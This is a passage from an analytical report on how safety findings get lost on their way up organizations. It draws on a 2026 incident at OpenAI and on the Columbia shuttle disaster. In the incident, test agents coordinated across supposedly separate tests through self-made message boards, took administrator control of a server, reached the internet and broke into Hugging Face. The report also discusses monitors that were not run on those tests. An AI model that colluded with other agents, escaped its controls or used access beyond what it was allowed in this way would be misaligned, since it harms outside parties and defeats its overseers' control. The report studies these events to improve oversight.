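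Of the three kinds of failure, this comes closest to overruling, because people who had the finding, and apparently understood its technical content, decided not to act on it. But nobody senior seems to have considered it, and the leaders who dealt with the next problem eight days later still did not know about the board. The low-level decision therefore also stopped the finding from reaching anyone more senior.

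### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July the agents used the server so heavily that it crashed. On 5 July responders opened a security incident and discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server. This finding reached people with the authority to act on it, and OpenAI took the server offline the same day. It also revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used to gain control, and brought a rebuilt server online. On 6 July it reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

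Agents were back on the internet within the first few minutes of 8 July (UTC), and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

OpenAI's leaders had responded to a repairable flaw in a server, but not to agents from supposedly separate tests working together to get around the company's controls. According to OpenAI, the existence of the board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders" responsible for detection and response at the time. The rebuild happened to erase the old messages, but it did not undo the training of the model behind the agents that created the second board. OpenAI had trained that model while the first board was available.

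This failure occurred mainly because the warning's meaning changed on its way to the leaders. They received a true account of the compromise, but in one department's terms. This could have happened without anyone softening the account. A security engineer naturally looks for the flaw and closes it, while a researcher who studies misalignment might have asked why the agents had sought control of the server and whether they would try again. OpenAI now says that recognizing such behaviour can require specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour).

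The leaders could presumably have kept the tests switched off for longer, but to see why they should, they needed to know about the May sighting or the results of the June investigation. A research team's sighting might understandably not reach them. It is harder to explain why the June results didn't, because on-call response staff and the leaders of incident response would normally belong to the same chain of command.

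Better escalation would not have helped between 8 and 13 July, because there were apparently no further warnings to pass on. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

### Nine days to make the connection

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to unexpected agent behaviour in an ExploitGym run, but at first they saw no connection between this and the break-in.

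OpenAI's responders made the connection on 20 July by comparing notes with Hugging Face. They had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, which had also turned up the name of OpenAI's server. If the people who contacted Hugging Face on 17 July had known that test agents had been reaching the internet, they might have asked a different question.

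OpenAI then moved fast, blocking ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, although it found one more version running on 29 July. It stopped training and using the main model on 25 July. Its leaders were evidently willing to stop work once they understood what was happening. This gives some support to the view that the earlier findings were lost or misread, but only limited support, because by then another company had suffered a public break-in and the decision to stop was much easier than it would have been in June.

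### Two employees' e-mails

One warning did reach OpenAI's top executives months before the incident, when two employees e-mailed them, the New York Times reported on 29 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries the opening of the report. The employees wrote that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests, either to gauge how advanced they were or to keep them secure. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

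On this evidence, the executives received the warning and overruled it. The warning was at least partly sound, since OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not run its monitors on the tests that led to the breach. A launch date is a legitimate concern, but it is not evidence that a test is safe to run. The executives may have had other reasons that do not appear in the messages the newspaper saw.

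The e-mails are still hard to place in the sequence because the report dates them only as "months before" the incident. They may precede the sighting in May, in which case the executives may not have had an actual example of an escaped agent to consider. The argument about timing makes little sense for the research prototype, which had no release date. It could have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released and which played a smaller part in the breach, or to other models.

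凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a longer Chinese account of the same New York Times report, adds that employees had for months raised concerns about the safety of testing. The two employees said that the company either ignored them or acted too slowly. Employees also said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. If this is right, a lot of exceptions were going to two people, one of whom also helps run the company, and Galbraith would have expected delays.

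OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes any security report or concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety problems. He accepted that OpenAI needs to move faster as models become more capable, and said it had slowed some development. His answer is reasonable but general, and it doesn't explain the executives' reported reply to the two employees.

A reporting channel also does not guarantee that reports reach the right people. 凤凰网 gives the example of Patrick Wardle, an outside security researcher whose team found a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations. The team submitted it through OpenAI's official reward programme, where the report stalled. According to Wardle, it reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company directly, all of whom responded promptly. The flaw had nothing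 to do with misaligned agents, but the episode suggests that personal contacts helped outside reports get attention at OpenAI in 2026.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) describes earlier complaints from staff, who told OpenAI's leaders and board that they were worried about how the company protected its secrets. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. This is only weak evidence of a pattern, because protecting secrets is a different job from monitoring tests, but the reported priority was similar.

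### What OpenAI admits and plans to change

OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its summary, published the same day, OpenAI wrote "should have" instead and added that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early signs of misalignment had contributed to the incident. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) similarly treats the breach as a failure of incident response. That description fits the events of June and July, but it fits the e-mails less well because the two employees were asking for better monitoring before there was any incident to respond to.

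OpenAI is now adding a four-part procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan. It describes most of the parts as work still to be done.

The first is a severity scale that sets which behaviours staff must escalate and how the company must respond at each level. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents, which is almost exactly what the unnamed team saw in May. Such a scale could have kept that finding from being lost, and it would have left the on-call staff less discretion on 27 June. But it depends on foresight, and a list drawn up in early May might well have omitted message boards.

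An escalation protocol comes next, meant to ensure that somebody assesses whatever a monitor or an employee detects and passes it to the right people. This also addresses the problem of lost findings, but it is less certain to preserve their meaning, since the person assessing a finding can misjudge it or describe it too narrowly, as happened in June and July.

OpenAI also intends to specify which teams must take part in a response, including security and safety staff. This is the best remedy for the misreading of 5 July, because it would bring together people who would otherwise each see half of the problem. But it only works if somebody first recognizes the problem as misalignment. On 5 July staff opened a security incident, and under the new procedure they might do so again and never call the other teams.

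The fourth part is clearer rules on who can pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. OpenAI has not identified who accepted the on-call advice in June or who allowed tests to resume on 7 July. With written rules, everyone would at least know at the time who was responsible for such decisions. The decisions could still be bad, because if an executive with a launch date to meet has the right to continue, the next pair of employees could receive the same answer as the last.

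Under a change OpenAI has already made, responders should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This may matter more than its position in the plan suggests, because it makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff apparently needed a reason to stop the run. It is unclear whether the 27 June alert would have been severe enough to trigger the new rule.

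None of this would have helped much with the two e-mails, because the employees were reporting that monitoring was missing, and a scale of agents' behaviours has no level for that. Requiring executives to give written reasons when they reject a safety concern would come closer to addressing the problem, as would requiring them to tell the board's safety committee. OpenAI's published plan includes neither requirement. It lists the committee and the Safety Advisory Group as overseers of the company's safety work, including the repairs, but doesn't indicate whether either body heard about the signals of May and June.

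Better escalation also depends on someone noticing the problem. In late September OpenAI disclosed that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and that a review had found earlier unauthorized access that nobody had noticed at the time. According to 凤凰网, the company then paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. Detection was evidently still poor, but this time the company acted on the finding.

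### The trouble with hindsight

Nobody stopped the tests, but the people involved did not have these dates in order, as a reader now does. OpenAI's table of key technical events contains 18 entries from before July, all describing what agents did, much of which investigators pieced together afterwards. The table omits both the sighting in May and the alert of 27 June. OpenAI has also published none of the messages its staff exchanged on those occasions, so it is hard to judge how reasonable their decisions looked at the time.

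OpenAI has not published the most important missing figure, which is how many similar signals came to nothing. Suppose responders received 200 alerts like the one of 27 June in a year, and pausing a test to investigate took half a day each time. Pausing for every alert would then take up 100 days of testing a year, perhaps to prevent a single breach. If there were only four such alerts, OpenAI would lose two days, and letting the run continue would look careless. Without the real number, readers can't tell whether the advice of 27 June was a sensible routine judgement, a serious mistake or something in between.

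There is some reason to lean towards the harsher view. When the on-call staff gave their advice, they had more to go on than an alarm. Responders had already established that agents were communicating through a channel nobody had given them and using it to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI later reviewed its training runs and found that agents rarely improvised such channels, but it used monitors it had improved with knowledge of the incident. Staff in June could not have known how rare the behaviour was.

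An earlier response might not have prevented the breach. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI did, since the company spoke only of responding earlier. The restart of 7 July suggests that if staff had stopped the run on 27 June, repaired the server and started again a few days later without monitoring, the result might have been much the same. To prevent the breach, staff would have needed to diagnose the problem correctly as well as respond earlier.

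Outsiders cannot yet settle these questions. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The team in May, the on-call staff in June and the leaders handling the outage had all made their decisions by 7 July.

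## What is lost when a finding is reported up the management chain?

The OpenAI leaders who rebuilt a compromised server in July 2026 had received a true but very incomplete account of the problem. Researchers who study organizations have long known that such accounts are common, and they explain them in two ways. People who pass a finding upward have to shorten it, and they often leave out the doubts. They may also change it because they care how their superiors will react.

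A better reporting form may remind a careful employee to mention a doubt, but it will help much less with an employee who would prefer the finding to go away.

### Conclusions go up and doubts stay behind

James March and Herbert Simon described the effect of shortening in *Organizations* (1958) and called it uncertainty absorption. Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence, so the recipient cannot check the reasoning and has to trust whoever did it. In the imaginary lab, the head of evaluations might read the red-teamer's three working answers, notice the specialist hesitate over one of them, and report that the model "does not provide meaningful help". The launch manager cannot tell whether this was an easy judgement or a very close one.

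Some of this is unavoidable, but the person who first turns the evidence into a conclusion may be fairly junior.

In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) measured how much doubt disappears in a single retelling, using online experiments with more than 5,000 people. Some participants listened to a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message passing it on. Their pay depended on how faithfully they conveyed it. Others heard either an original forecast or a retelling, then stated what they believed. The researchers varied whether the forecast predicted a rise or a fall and how reliable it sounded.

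Retelling a forecast removed 34 per cent of the information about what it predicted, but 91 per cent of the information about how reliable it was. People who heard the original forecasts changed their expectations about twice as much after a reliable one as after an unreliable one, while those who heard retellings reacted about equally to both. Retelling made weak forecasts sound firmer and well-supported ones sound weaker, so decision makers at a lab could underrate a solid finding as easily as they could overrate a shaky one.

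Even the longest tenth of the retellings, which were about as long as the originals, mentioned reliability less than 30 per cent of the time, so lack of space does not explain the omission. The speakers could remember how reliable the forecast was when the researchers asked, and they considered this as important as the prediction, but it tended not to come to mind while they were talking. The difference disappeared when the researchers put a reminder on the recording screen to convey both the prediction and its reliability. The main results also held when the original forecasts contained percentages, so a lab should not assume that a confidence interval will be passed on because it is a number.

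These participants relayed economic news to strangers, aloud and only once. Less may be lost in written reports, and more when a finding passes through several managers. But the experiments show that expressions of doubt can be lost even when people are trying to relay the news accurately and have no boss to please.

Something similar seems to happen in real hierarchies. Graeber and colleagues cite a 2014 RAND Corporation retrospective on the 2002 US intelligence estimate about Iraqi weapons. RAND found that the estimate's executive summary omitted several qualifiers from the full report, and that officials treated the conclusions "increasingly definitively" as the draft rose through the chain of command. Some of those officials may have had reasons to want firmer conclusions, though, so this case does not isolate the effect of summarizing.

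### Reports from people with something to lose

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that ambitious subordinates learn to tell their superiors what the superiors want to hear. Anthony Downs argued similarly in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that officials tend to exaggerate what reflects well on them and play down what does not, because they depend on their superiors for promotion and pay.

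A head of evaluations who is worried about her standing could make a finding sound better without lying, by reporting how often the model refuses to help rather than how often it helps. If her superior suspects this and discounts all her good news, he will misread her when she is being candid.

Some direct evidence supports the theory. In a 1962 survey of managers in American companies, William Read compared what subordinates saw as their main problems with what their superiors thought those problems were. The subordinates who most wanted promotion communicated their problems least accurately, particularly if they did not trust the superior. The survey cannot establish that ambition caused the distortion, but the pattern is what Tullock and Downs would have predicted.

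### The arithmetic of a chain

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, built a simple model of such losses, in which subordinates at each level of a firm carry out only part of what their superior intends. The losses compound with each additional level, which helps explain why firms cannot grow indefinitely. Losses compound in the same way when messages travel up the hierarchy.

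Suppose the red-teamer's warning passes through four people in turn, and each relays it intact with probability 0.8. The chance that it reaches the decision maker intact is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, even though none of the four is especially careless.

If the red-teamer also sends the warning by a second route, through four other people who are each just as likely to pass it on, the decision maker misses it only if both routes fail. TheTL;DR is that it arrives with probability 1 − (1 − 0.41)², or 65 per cent. This assumes that the routes are independent, which they seldom are. If both end with the same manager, the warning must reach her through three people on at least one route, and she must then pass it on. The probability of that is (1 − (1 − 0.8³)²) × 0.8, or 61 per cent. The gain shrinks further as the routes share more people.

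| Managers that the two routes share | Chance that the warning arrives | Gain over a single route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 24 points |
| One | 61% | 20 points |
| Two | 56% | 15 points |
| Three | 49% | 8 points |
| All four | 41% | None |

Sharing one manager loses only four percentage points because she passes on warnings as reliably as everyone else. If she passes on only 40 per cent, perhaps because she is responsible for the launch date, a single route through her delivers 20 per cent of warnings and two routes deliver 30 per cent. Adding more routes through her can never raise the share delivered above 40 per cent. If the second route avoids her, the two routes together deliver 53 per cent.

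The original route could also be improved. Raising each person's reliability from 0.8 to 0.9 would deliver 66 per cent of warnings, slightly more than adding a second route with four more people. Removing one relay instead would deliver 51 per cent.

The figure of 0.8 is invented, and real managers do not pass on warnings at random. If everyone at a company believes that a certain kind of finding is harmless, two routes can fail together even if they share no managers. But a shared manager who hears the same warning from two people may take it more seriously. The model also treats an altered warning as missing, though it could be worse than no warning because it reassures the person who receives it.

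### Three requests and one manager

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is an unusually good case for studying these problems, because investigators published the e-mails, slides and meeting transcripts. About 82 seconds after launch on 16 January, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank. According to NASA (2013), the foam struck the underside of the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the shuttle. As the shuttle returned to Earth on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

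Photo analysts noticed the strike the day after launch and e-mailed a video clip to hundreds of people, so the observation itself was not lost. But the clip did not show how badly the foam had damaged the wing, so they wanted the US military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, counted three separate requests for such images. Its account of them, which Spaceflight Now reproduced, is almost a test of the calculation above.

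On 17 January the head of the photo analysts asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, for images. On 21 January a contractor's manager told Lambert Austin, who ran shuttle systems integration, that his engineers were interested in them too. The same day the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the strike, asked its co-chair Rodney Rocha to request images. Managers running the mission had taken little part in the team's work, so Rocha sent the request to his own engineering department. As a result, shuttle managers saw it as something engineers would like to have rather than something the mission needed.

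Hale and Austin contacted the military about images without permission from Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team. When Ham found out, she asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. They knew of none, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham later said she had not known that the debris team wanted images, but the board pointed out that she had never asked the team.

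The three requests started in different places, but they all depended on Ham, and so did the alternatives. On 23 January a colleague offered to help Rocha make a request through Mission Control, but Rocha declined because he thought the same managers would still have to support it. NASA's highest-ranking safety official heard about the idea of getting images and also deferred to those managers.

The answer also lost content on its way down. The debris team took the cancellation as a final refusal of its own request, although the cancellation was partly a response to the photo analysts. A contractor's manager had told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked what this meant, most members of the team shrugged. They could not prove that they needed the images without first having them. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the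 refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

### From forty minutes to three

Meanwhile, the debris team had to estimate the damage without the images, using a program called Crater. Engineers had validated Crater on projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, but the team estimated the foam's volume at 1,200 cubic inches or more. Crater predicted damage deeper than the shuttle's protective tiles, but the team discounted this because the program had overestimated damage in the small tests. The engineers knew their analysis was shaky. The table shows what happened to their doubts through the morning of 24 January.

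| Stage | What became of the doubts |
|---|---|
| Slides | The engineers put the 640-fold difference between the foam and the test projectiles at the bottom of a slide. The title referred to "conservatism". |
| Briefing at 7 a.m., 40 minutes | The engineers stressed that they did not know where the foam had struck and that they were using Crater far outside its tested range. |
| Mission Management Team at 8 a.m., about 3 minutes | Don McCormack, who had heard the briefing, mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but not Crater's limits. He showed no slides. |
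| Log entry at 8.59 a.m. | "No safety of flight issue", but probably some tiles to repair. |
| Official minutes | No mention of the foam strike. |

Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, analysed the slide after the accident and found that the engineers had used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings ranging from barely detectable to deadly. The board thought a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realizing that it concerned a threat to life.

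The Columbia engineering team concluded that its analysis did not show a danger to the flight, and by 26 January Rocha agreed, though most of the engineers still wanted images. It would therefore be wrong to infer that the engineers knew Columbia was doomed and the managers suppressed the news. Ham missed how weak the grounds for reassurance were, which is the kind of loss that March and Simon described.

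Ham and her colleagues were also ready to accept the reassurance. Foam had hit shuttles before without destroying one, and a review three months earlier had accepted the risk. Calvin Schomburg, an engineer whom managers trusted on the tiles, told them that any damage would only need repairs after landing. He was not an expert on the different material at the front edge of the wing, where the foam may have struck. Ham also thought that little could be done about any damage, although the board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible.

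Yet in e-mails on 22 January the managers correctly identified the front edge as a critical area and asked whether the foam had carried enough energy to cause a burn-through. Ham had already called the earlier argument for flying despite foam losses "lousy". If that argument failed, NASA would have to delay the next mission, whose launch she was due to help manage. This gave her an interest in the reassuring answer, though she may well have believed it.

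Selective reporting also happened lower down. Bob Daugherty, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, ran after-hours simulations of a landing with two flat tyres. He sent his favourable results to a wide group that included the debris team, but shared the worst scenario only with his own managers and a few engineers. None of these results reached the Mission Management Team.

### Structural secrecy

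The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "structural secrecy" for part of this problem in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of NASA's earlier shuttle disaster. It means that an organization's structure, including its division of labour, procedures and categories, prevents people from knowing or correctly interpreting what is going on, even when nobody is hiding anything.

For example, when foam broke off during a NASA flight in October 2002, managers labeled it an "action" instead of the more serious "In-Flight Anomaly", so the rules did not require anyone to discuss it at the review before Columbia's launch. One of NASA's main problem databases also included only foam strikes with the more serious label, so an engineer looking for a trend there would have seen too few cases. At OpenAI, opening a "security incident" in July 2026 may have had a similar effect, because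 the label determined which specialists looked at the problem.

In Columbia's case, some of the missing information was classified. According to the board, nobody in the mission's operational chain of command had the clearance to know what military cameras could do. Managers still argued that the images would not be good enough.

Vaughan's idea is harder to test than the relay model. Every large organization, including those that never have a disaster, divides its labour and sorts problems into categories, so structural secrecy alone cannot explain why one fails. Vaughan also worked on the Columbia investigation, so the board's similar conclusions do not independently confirm her theory. The idea is still useful because it gives readers a reason to examine the forms and categories that a company might otherwise treat as neutral.

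### What a hierarchy is good for

If all safety findings bypassed managers, leaders could have too many to review, so someone has to decide which ones deserve their attention. NASA, for example, tracked 5,396 hazards on the shuttle in its list of critical items. A leader who spent ten minutes on each would need about 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work.

A good chain of managers can filter out mistaken warnings very well because each manager screens what the last one passed on. Losses of serious warnings in a poor chain compound in the same way. Suppose each of four managers passes on 90 per cent of serious warnings but only 50 per cent of mistaken ones. The decision maker will then receive 66 per cent of the serious warnings and 6 per cent of the mistaken ones. If every tester reported directly to the decision maker, they would receive every warning of both kinds. But managers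 need evidence to tell the two kinds apart, and if the first manager passes on only a conclusion, the other three have little to judge by.

How well senior managers set priorities also depends on the judgements made below them. Spaceflight Now reported that Columbia's managers talked at length about minor temperature problems in a research module and about the shuttle's landing weight, but said surprisingly little about the foam.

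Hierarchy also makes somebody responsible. After the images episode, a NASA liaison officer asked the military to accept only requests that came through official channels, so that potential problems would not alarm people before anyone had checked them. That is a sensible rule for an agency that must not waste military resources on every engineer's idea, although it looks terrible in hindsight.

In some respects NASA's hierarchy was too weak. The debris team should have become a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and a place under the shuttle programme's managers. Without that status, it had a deadline but nobody to direct its work, a position the board called "organizational limbo". The Mission Management Team met only five times during the 16-day flight, although the rules required daily meetings. If NASA had used its hierarchy as intended, the engineers could have had a manager responsible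 for their problem and more chances to explain it.

### Keeping the content intact

A lab can change what managers pass on without removing them from the chain, most easily by requiring a statement of uncertainty in every summary, including the slide that an executive sees. For the imaginary finding, it might read: "Three of fifty attempts gave apparently working help. The true rate could be anywhere from 1 to 17 per cent. The specialist thinks two of the answers would work." This measure has the best evidence, since a simple reminder eliminated the extra loss of reliability in the experiments by Graeber and colleagues. It would probably help less if a manager wants to leave out the doubts, though readers would at least notice a blank space under "uncertainty".

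Attaching the original finding lets a sceptical reader check the summary, and may make the summary's writer more careful. A lab's original may contain dangerous biological information, so the company might have to restrict it to a few cleared readers. Attachments also don't help if nobody reads them, and neither McCormack's staff nor the Mission Management Team asked for a technical paper on the foam analysis. It would therefore be sensible to make one person responsible for comparing the summary with the evidence.

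The people who did the work can also present it themselves. When McCormack said that the tile damage could be significant, Ham asked what he meant, and he gave a halting answer about losing an entire tile. One of the analysts could have explained how little they knew about the damage. But engineers who attend the meeting may still not speak up. According to the board, members of the debris team kept quiet when Ham invited comments, partly because she outranked them and had already stated her conclusion. Authors need their own place on the agenda, and the decision maker should ask for their doubts before giving an opinion.

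Finally, a company can allow staff to skip a level. In the relay model, skipping one of the four managers raises the chance that a finding reaches the decision maker from 41 to 51 per cent. Skipping two raises it to 64 per cent, almost as high as adding a separate second route would. The employee can copy in the managers she skips so that they can correct her if she is wrong. Skipping only helps if it bypasses the manager who would have stopped the finding, and the decision maker will have to tolerate some false alarms. Explicit permission might have been enough for Rocha, who said that the chain of command had held him back, but it would help an employee who feared retaliation less.

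## Do liaison roles and cross-team groups carry findings better?

In May 2026, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board. OpenAI acknowledged that its security leaders did not have this information in July. Sending the finding up through research managers and down to security would have given each manager a chance to shorten or stop it. A direct link between the team and security might have worked better, and companies can create one in several ways.

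### From a quick message to a second boss

Galbraith ordered lateral relations by the resources they take. He expected organizations to adopt the more demanding ones only when their work required it, and to keep using the less demanding ones as well. Two of the examples in the table are real, both from OpenAI, and the rest are hypothetical. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a standing team. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what amounts to a very short-lived task force, in which the most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams together.

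| Lateral relation | How it works | Example in an AI lab | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | Two people who share a problem talk to each other | A red-teamer messages the engineer who trained the model | A little time, and often no record |
| Liaison role | One person handles regular contact between two units | A misalignment researcher joins the security team's incident calls | Part of one person's week |
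| Task force | People from several units work on one problem and then disband | Safety, security and research staff respond to a severe alert | Interrupted work, and knowledge that scatters afterwards |
| Standing team | A permanent group handles a recurring kind of problem | The Safety Advisory Group | Regular hours from senior staff |
| Integrating role | A full-time coordinator connects units without being their boss | A coordinator follows every open finding about one model until launch | A salary, and friction with managers |
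| Matrix | Some employees answer to two bosses | A biosecurity specialist answers to the head of safety and the head of a model team | Two sets of managers and their disputes |

Direct contact suits a problem that two people share. The red-teamer's three working answers involved seven people, who form 21 pairs, and nobody could keep 21 private conversations consistent. A meeting takes less time, but a group of twelve that meets for an hour a week still uses about 600 person-hours a year, roughly a third of a full-time job, not counting preparation and follow-up.

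### What made integrators effective

The best-known evidence on integrators comes from *Organization and Environment* (1967), by Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School. They studied six plastics companies, two packaged food companies and two container companies. The plastics companies had to keep up with changing science and markets, while the container business was much more stable.

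The most successful plastics companies had departments with very different goals and time horizons that still worked well together. This is difficult because the differences that make a research department good at its work also make it harder for sales to agree with it. Container companies could rely on ordinary managers to coordinate. In Galbraith's summary of the data, integrators, whose job is to coordinate departments, made up 22 per cent of managers in plastics, 17 per cent in foods and none in containers. If AI labs resemble the plastics makers, a single coordinator for the whole company is unlikely to be enough.

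All six plastics companies had a department for integrating the others, so having one could not explain why some did better. Lawrence and Lorsch found that the effective integrators had an outlook somewhere between those of the departments they connected. They got their influence from what they knew rather than their rank, and felt that their rewards depended on the success of the whole product. They also brought disagreements into the open and worked through them, whereas less effective integrators smoothed them over or let the stronger side win.

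In the imaginary lab, an effective integrator would understand both the biology and the launch schedule. If the specialist and the launch manager disagreed about the three answers, the integrator would make them argue about the answers themselves. An integrator who smoothed the disagreement over might produce a phrase such as "a low rate of concerning answers", which both could accept because it leaves their disagreement unresolved.

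The finding about rewards is harder to apply to a lab. Lawrence and Lorsch judged companies by commercial performance, and an integrator whose bonus depends on a successful launch has a reason to play down the three answers. A lab would have to reward the integrator for bringing serious problems to a decision, even when they delay the product.

Ten companies are also a small sample, and successful companies may find it easier to pay for integrators. In 1973 Henry Tosi, Ramon Aldag and Ronald Storey examined the questionnaire that Lawrence and Lorsch had used to measure uncertainty and found it unreliable. The description of good integrators is plausible and useful, but it isn't a tested method for improving safety.

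### Central unit, embedded staff or both

A lab must also decide where its safety specialists work and whom they answer to. In a central safety unit, specialists can compare results across models using the same standards, and their manager is not responsible for launching the product. But they may hear about a model late, and its engineers may see them as inspectors.

Embedding specialists in model teams creates something close to Galbraith's self-contained unit. A red-teamer can ask a training engineer about a model's odd answer the same afternoon, and may learn of a planned change before anyone writes it down. But the specialists may come to depend on the people whose work they assess. The Columbia investigators found this at NASA, where the safety organization relied on the shuttle programme for its resources, so cost and schedule pressures could influence safety discussions without anyone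 intending it.

A lab can also combine the two by having a specialist work with the model team every day while the central unit hires her, pays her and judges her performance. This gives her two ways to report a finding. It costs more, and she may spend a lot of time explaining each boss's views to the other. It helps less if both bosses answer to the same executive, because that executive can block a finding whichever way she reports it.

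### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

OpenAI reorganized its safety staff in July 2026, and accounts differ on whether it did so another time that summer. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) reported that the July change placed the company's safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving.

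Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that safety work needed an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* also quotes him as writing that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. Both arguments can be correct, because putting the safety team inside research can help a finding arrive earlier and also make it easier to set aside.

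In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and developed ways to prevent it. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the restructuring would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

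OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget corrected an earlier version of its story, apologized, and said it understood that the only change to the team was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed the division by subject. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as a team, since OpenAI had already spread its preparedness work across several groups by 2025.

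The difference would matter most for a finding that crosses subjects. Suppose a model discovers a software flaw that lets it alter the records of its own training. This concerns both cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In a single preparedness team, specialists in the two subjects would share a manager whose job includes noticing such connections. If the Financial Times is right, they may work in different teams, and one would have to think of contacting the other. Constantin concluded in the original article that "no single team now holds the whole picture". If OpenAI is right, both specialists' reports go to Jain, who can combine them, although she also manages the rest of the company's safety work.

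A finding within one subject should reach decision makers reasonably well under either arrangement. On 7 August, about a week after the reported change, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities, then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. The finding clearly reached people who could act, but the case is weak evidence for the new structure because much of the testing may have happened before the change and nobody had to combine results from different subjects.

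The preparedness staff are not independent of research in either account. If Jain still reports to Glaese, as she did in July, the staff's findings go to an executive who is also responsible for research. The Safety Advisory Group can bring in other leaders, but it depends on what the specialists send it.

Frequent reorganization probably also makes it harder for findings to reach the right people. An employee with a strange result needs to know who would understand it, and every reorganization makes some of that knowledge out of date. The Next Web lists three earlier teams that OpenAI closed: Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness that October and Mission Alignment in February 2026.

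### Why groups discuss what everyone already knows

Bringing the right specialists together helps only if they share what they know. Suppose three people at the imaginary lab must recommend whether to release or delay the model, and the five facts in the table are equally important.

| Fact | Favours | Who knows it before the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| The model passed the standard tests | Release | All three |
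| Customers have already waited two months | Release | All three |
| The three working answers go well beyond what a novice could find elsewhere | Delay | Biosecurity specialist |
| The planned filter misses one of the prompts | Delay | Safeguards engineer |
| The release version refuses less often than the tested version | Delay | Training engineer |

Each of the three people knows the same two reasons to release and a different reason to delay, so all three start out in favour of release. Together they have three reasons to delay and only two to release. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because nobody can see the better choice until they combine their information.

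In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups share information that only some members have. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. When every member read all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose the strongest candidate. When the researchers divided the information among members so that this candidate's advantages were hard to see, only 18 per cent did. Each group as a whole had the same information in both cases, but discussion did little to bring out what members held separately.

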